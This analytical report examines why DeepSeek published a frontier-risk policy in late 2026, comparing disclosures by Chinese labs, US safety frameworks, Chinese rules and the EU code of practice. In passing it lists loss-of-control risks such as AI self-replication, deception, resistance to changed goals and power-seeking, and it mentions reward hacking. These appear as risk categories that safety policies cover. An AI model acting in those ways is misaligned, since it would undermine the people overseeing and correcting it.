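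Comparing DeepSeek with similar labs can help separate the effect of state favour from changes that affected every lab. Suppose, with invented figures, that DeepSeek went from publishing safety tests for none of its models to publishing them for 40 percent. If similar labs without official favour went from 5 to 35 percent over the same period, then 30 of DeepSeek's 40 points probably came from something that affected all the labs, and its special status could explain the remaining 10 or so. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that DeepSeek would have changed about as much as the other labs without state favour, and that the other labs did not receive such favour themselves.

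The second assumption is false in China, where the same regulators oversee every lab and the state favours several of them to some degree. The comparison can therefore show whether DeepSeek's status made a difference, but not whether the Chinese state did.

### What other Chinese labs did

Until the autumn of 2026, Chinese AI developers usually published no safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and nine had one by the day of launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, though the companies may have tested them in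 private.

Officials may have known more than the public about the risks of Chinese models. In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two models from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but CAICT reports most results without naming the model.

Then five labs acted within about six weeks.

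| Lab | Relation to the state | Step in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Start-up on Fortune's list of national champions | 23 October: announces that it removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Tencent | Large private company; its founder sat in the front row at the Xi meeting | November: limits cybersecurity data in Hy4 and publishes a system card with outside tests |
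| Zhipu | Start-up that had money from several city governments by early 2025; the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the time | By the end of November: reviews the security of GLM 5.3 and releases the weights in stages |
| Alibaba | Large private company that regulators fined heavily in 2021; its founder also sat in the front row | By the end of November: adds guardrails to its flagship model and keeps a more powerful version closed |
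| DeepSeek | Access to top leaders since 2025, state shareholders since June 2026 | 25 November: Concordia AI's evaluation. 3 December: risk policy |

Moonshot's step is the best documented. The company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the practice environments it used for reinforcement learning, but kept general programming skills. On its internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the new model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these measures (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026), so the new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

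Its stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like DeepSeek's tiers, that limit moves whenever someone else releases a stronger model. If K3.1 Pro is now the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks, its release has also raised the score below which DeepSeek's policy requires only an ordinary assessment.

The commerce ministry proposed its export controls a week before Moonshot's announcement. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and would restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. It can't have prompted Moonshot to filter its training data unless the company knew of it well in advance, because filtering has to happen before or during training, and training a model of about three trillion parameters takes much longer than a week. The draft may still have affected how Moonshot presented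 the model.

Before Moonshot released the weights of its previous model, Kimi K3, foreign government testers had already reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The same tests found that its ability was limited. According to TechInformed, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. Moonshot therefore had reason to expect that outsiders would run similar tests on its next model.

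Tencent published more. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, it promised to release weights and system cards (Tencent, 2026). *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company had limited cybersecurity training data to reduce misuse. The system card is 81 pages long. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card. DeepSeek's commissioned evaluation followed about three weeks later.

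The information on Zhipu and Alibaba is less detailed and comes from the same column, which gives no exact dates or test results. Alibaba might have kept its stronger version closed for reasons that had little to do with safety, since lab leaders had described its closed models that summer as a business choice.

The companies did not take these steps in order of official favour. Moonshot and Tencent acted before DeepSeek, and companies with quite different relations to the state all acted at about the same time. DeepSeek is the only one of the five known to have published a general policy with conditions for releasing weights. Zhipu is not known to have done so, despite its promise in Seoul.

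### What American labs publish

Leading American labs had such policies much earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies, most of them American and none Chinese. The first of these policies appeared in September 2023, more than three years before DeepSeek's. The table compares the nine elements METR looks for with press accounts of DeepSeek's policy.

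| Element | Companies with it, of 12 | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Partly: tiers relative to other models, and red lines without published numbers |
| Security of the weights against theft | 11 | None reported |
| Safeguards when a model is in use | 12 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | None reported |
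| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Partly: tests without guardrails, but none reported with the refusals trained away |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Yes |
| Accountability | 12 | Partly: an internal committee |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | Yes |

DeepSeek's policy covers much of what labs abroad usually cover. Security against theft matters for a model that DeepSeek has decided to withhold, even though the company gives its weights away.

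The missing conditions for halting development are a bigger difference, and American labs had gone further since METR's count. 刘 reports that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that it had paused training internal models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January.

Some of American labs' openness is also required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A government can therefore make labs more open about risk, and whether Beijing has done so depends on what its rules require.

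### What Chinese officials required

The official measures that legally bind DeepSeek mainly concern content control, and those that deal with systemic risk impose no duty on any company.

- **Registration of models, since August 2023:** Binding. Companies must pass a security assessment and register generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The internet regulator runs the system, and its main concern is content control.
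- **Labelling rules, September 2025:** Binding, and about content. Services must mark text, images and sound that AI has generated.
- **Ethics measures, April 2026:** Binding. The rules behind the ethics committees cover both human control and the political order, and build on general ethics rules that the science ministry and others had issued.
- **A national safety benchmark, July 2026:** In preparation. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes a state-led project that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.
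- **AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 14 September 2026:** Guidance, covering both content control and systemic risk.
- **Talks between Xi and Trump, September 2026:** An agreement between governments, with no duties for companies.
- **Draft export controls, 16 October 2026:** Not yet in force. They would bind companies, and part of the draft concerns cyberattacks.

A national standards committee, TC260, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the internet regulator's guidance, and the government issued it at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control. One of the framework's five principles includes preventing loss of control, though the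 committee also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. The 2025 edition had already warned of loss of control, although Thorbecke presents it as new in this version. Officials had therefore been raising the subject for a year before the labs acted, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also describes preparation already under way.

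*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), written for an American think tank, reports that at the September talks in Washington the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither side agreed to slow down. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's official account had one line on preventing AI's security risks and keeping AI under human control.

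Lee argues that Chinese officials worry less about what a model might do than about the party's control over information and society. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk and began with political security, including fabricated videos of leaders. Lee writes that the pressing danger for a Chinese developer is a violation involving politically sensitive content, which can jeopardise its business. The people in China who study frontier risk have far less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries.

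This weakens the duty view but doesn't refute it. Of the binding rules, only the ethics measures come close to the subject of DeepSeek's risk policy, and they don't require a company to publish one. But officials have announced plans for a law on the whole life cycle of AI, so a lab might write a policy now to influence the law or prepare for it.

### The European Union, customers and investors

DeepSeek's wording suggests European influence. In the policy's introduction, which 每日经济新闻 quotes, the company writes that people usually call these dangers "systemic risks" or "frontier risks", and then adopts "systemic risk" for both. That is the legal term in the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open ones. The Seoul commitments and the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have "frontier" in their titles.

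The resemblance goes beyond the term. The EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet those duties, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek names the same four but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Under loss of control, the code lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changed goals, power-seeking and the autonomous creation of other AI systems. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy contain nearly the same list in the same order. Somebody at DeepSeek, or at an organisation whose text DeepSeek used, almost certainly worked from the European code.

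That doesn't mean that DeepSeek wrote its policy to comply with European law. The company is not known to have signed the code, and its tiers fit the code's requirements poorly. The passage that METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A DeepSeek model at L3 has no tier above it, and the red lines that might serve as one have no published numbers. The company may instead have borrowed the best-developed list available.

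The dates are still consistent with European pressure as a cause. The code appeared in July 2025 and the duties began that August. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026, four months before DeepSeek published its policy.

Pressure from foreign customers is a weaker explanation. Meinhardt and colleagues report that by late 2025 Chinese open models seemed to be reaching more users than American ones by some measures, such as downloads and the number of modified versions, though they warn that nobody has complete figures. A bank or hospital abroad might well ask for safety documents before building on a Chinese model. But R1 spread around the world with almost none, so most early users evidently did not insist on them.

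No investor is known to have asked for a safety policy, though the planned stock-market listing gave them a reason to. They had little leverage, because DeepSeek reportedly refused to negotiate terms with most of them, and only one state shareholder has a vote.

### DeepSeek's steps against the dates

| Date | DeepSeek | Chinese officials | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Signs industry safety commitments | A ministry think tank announces them | Seoul commitments, seven months earlier |
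| January–February 2025 | Releases R1 with almost nothing on risk | Li and Xi meetings | Sudden fame; a model near the frontier |
| September 2025 | Posts a note for users and test results in Nature; reportedly withholds a risk evaluation | Labelling rules; second governance framework | Peer review; EU duties begin in August |
| December 2025 | Releases V3.2 without safety tests in its report | AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in October | Few Chinese labs publish tests |
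| April–October 2026 | Releases V4; discusses reward hacking by October | Ethics measures; first state shareholder; third framework; Washington talks; draft export controls | Stronger models; EU fines possible from August; SemiAnalysis count; Moonshot's data removal |
| November–December 2026 | Concordia AI publishes its evaluation on 25 November; DeepSeek publishes its risk policy on 3 December, which soon reportedly disappears from its website | Shenzhen talks; state investors named in the company register; plans for an AI law | Tencent's system card; OpenAI's pause in training; listing plans; on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive calls for a speed limit on AI that improves itself |

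The possible causes appeared over the same period, and nearly all of them were present by the autumn of 2026. The fact that one came shortly before the policy is therefore almost worthless as evidence that it caused the policy. The content of each step is more useful evidence.

### Which explanation fits each step

DeepSeek's September 2025 note to users best fits the view that the company acted because rules required it to. DeepSeek posted the note as the labelling rules took effect, together with a notice on how it would label AI-generated content. Those rules concerned content control, so the note covered hallucinations and harmful text but not systemic risk. The note is evidence that DeepSeek responds to binding rules and gives regulators roughly what they ask for.

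The ordinary-lab view is more convincing for the test results in Nature. No Chinese rule required them, and Nature's news team reported that DeepSeek had clarified details about the model's safety in response to the referees' comments. A lab outside China submitting the same paper would have faced similar questions. The state's favour did not prevent publication, which counts against the secrecy view.

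The withheld evaluation and the silence about V3.2 fit the secrecy view and the ordinary-lab view equally well. A favoured lab might hide bad results, but 813 of the 857 releases that SemiAnalysis counted also had no safety disclosure, and most came from other companies. Knowing who decided to withhold the evaluation, and why, would help to distinguish the two views. If managers withheld it to save work or protect sales, DeepSeek was behaving like its rivals. If they gave the results to a ministry and an official asked them not to publish, that would support both the secrecy view and the private version of the duty view.

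Concordia AI's evaluation could be a response to official concern about loss of control, or to Tencent, whose outside tests appeared three weeks earlier. An evaluation with 36 parts takes time to plan and run, so DeepSeek probably commissioned it before Tencent published its system card, though in a small industry DeepSeek may have known about Tencent's tests in advance. If DeepSeek signed the contract before September, neither the third framework nor the Washington talks could have caused the evaluation.

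After state investors bought in between June and October 2026, DeepSeek allowed the most revealing examination of its models so far. On the secrecy view, disclosure should instead have fallen as the state became more involved. The duty view predicts the increase in disclosure, but Tencent and Moonshot took comparable steps in the same weeks, so DeepSeek's new shareholders explain little of it.

The risk policy has several origins. Its committee has the name and much of the function that the Chinese ethics measures prescribe, which supports the duty view. Its four risks follow the European code, and its red lines come from the Shanghai framework. The policy sets no conditions for halting development, which is also consistent with the government's position. Beijing wants AI under human control, but in September its foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".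 The omission also suits any company that wants to keep training models.

The strength of DeepSeek's models doesn't explain why it was the one to publish a policy. Concordia AI found V4-Pro-0813 less dangerous than the best open-weight models in every area, so if strength were the reason, Moonshot should have published one first. DeepSeek may have been preparing for a much stronger model of its own. Its status may also have mattered, either because officials expected more of it or because its fame made a published policy more valuable. These two effects of status are hard to tell apart from outside, because the model that made DeepSeek famous also earned it much of its standing with officials.

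Evidence from the next year could help distinguish between these explanations. If Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu publish policies with similar committees and tiers within a few months, a ministry has probably asked for them or an industry alliance has circulated a template. If DeepSeek files with the EU's AI Office or signs its code, European law would better explain the choice of risks. If DeepSeek's next model is the strongest open one in some dangerous area, the company will have more to disclose and more reason to hide it. Its model card will then be a better test of the secrecy view than anything it published about a model that trailed its rivals.
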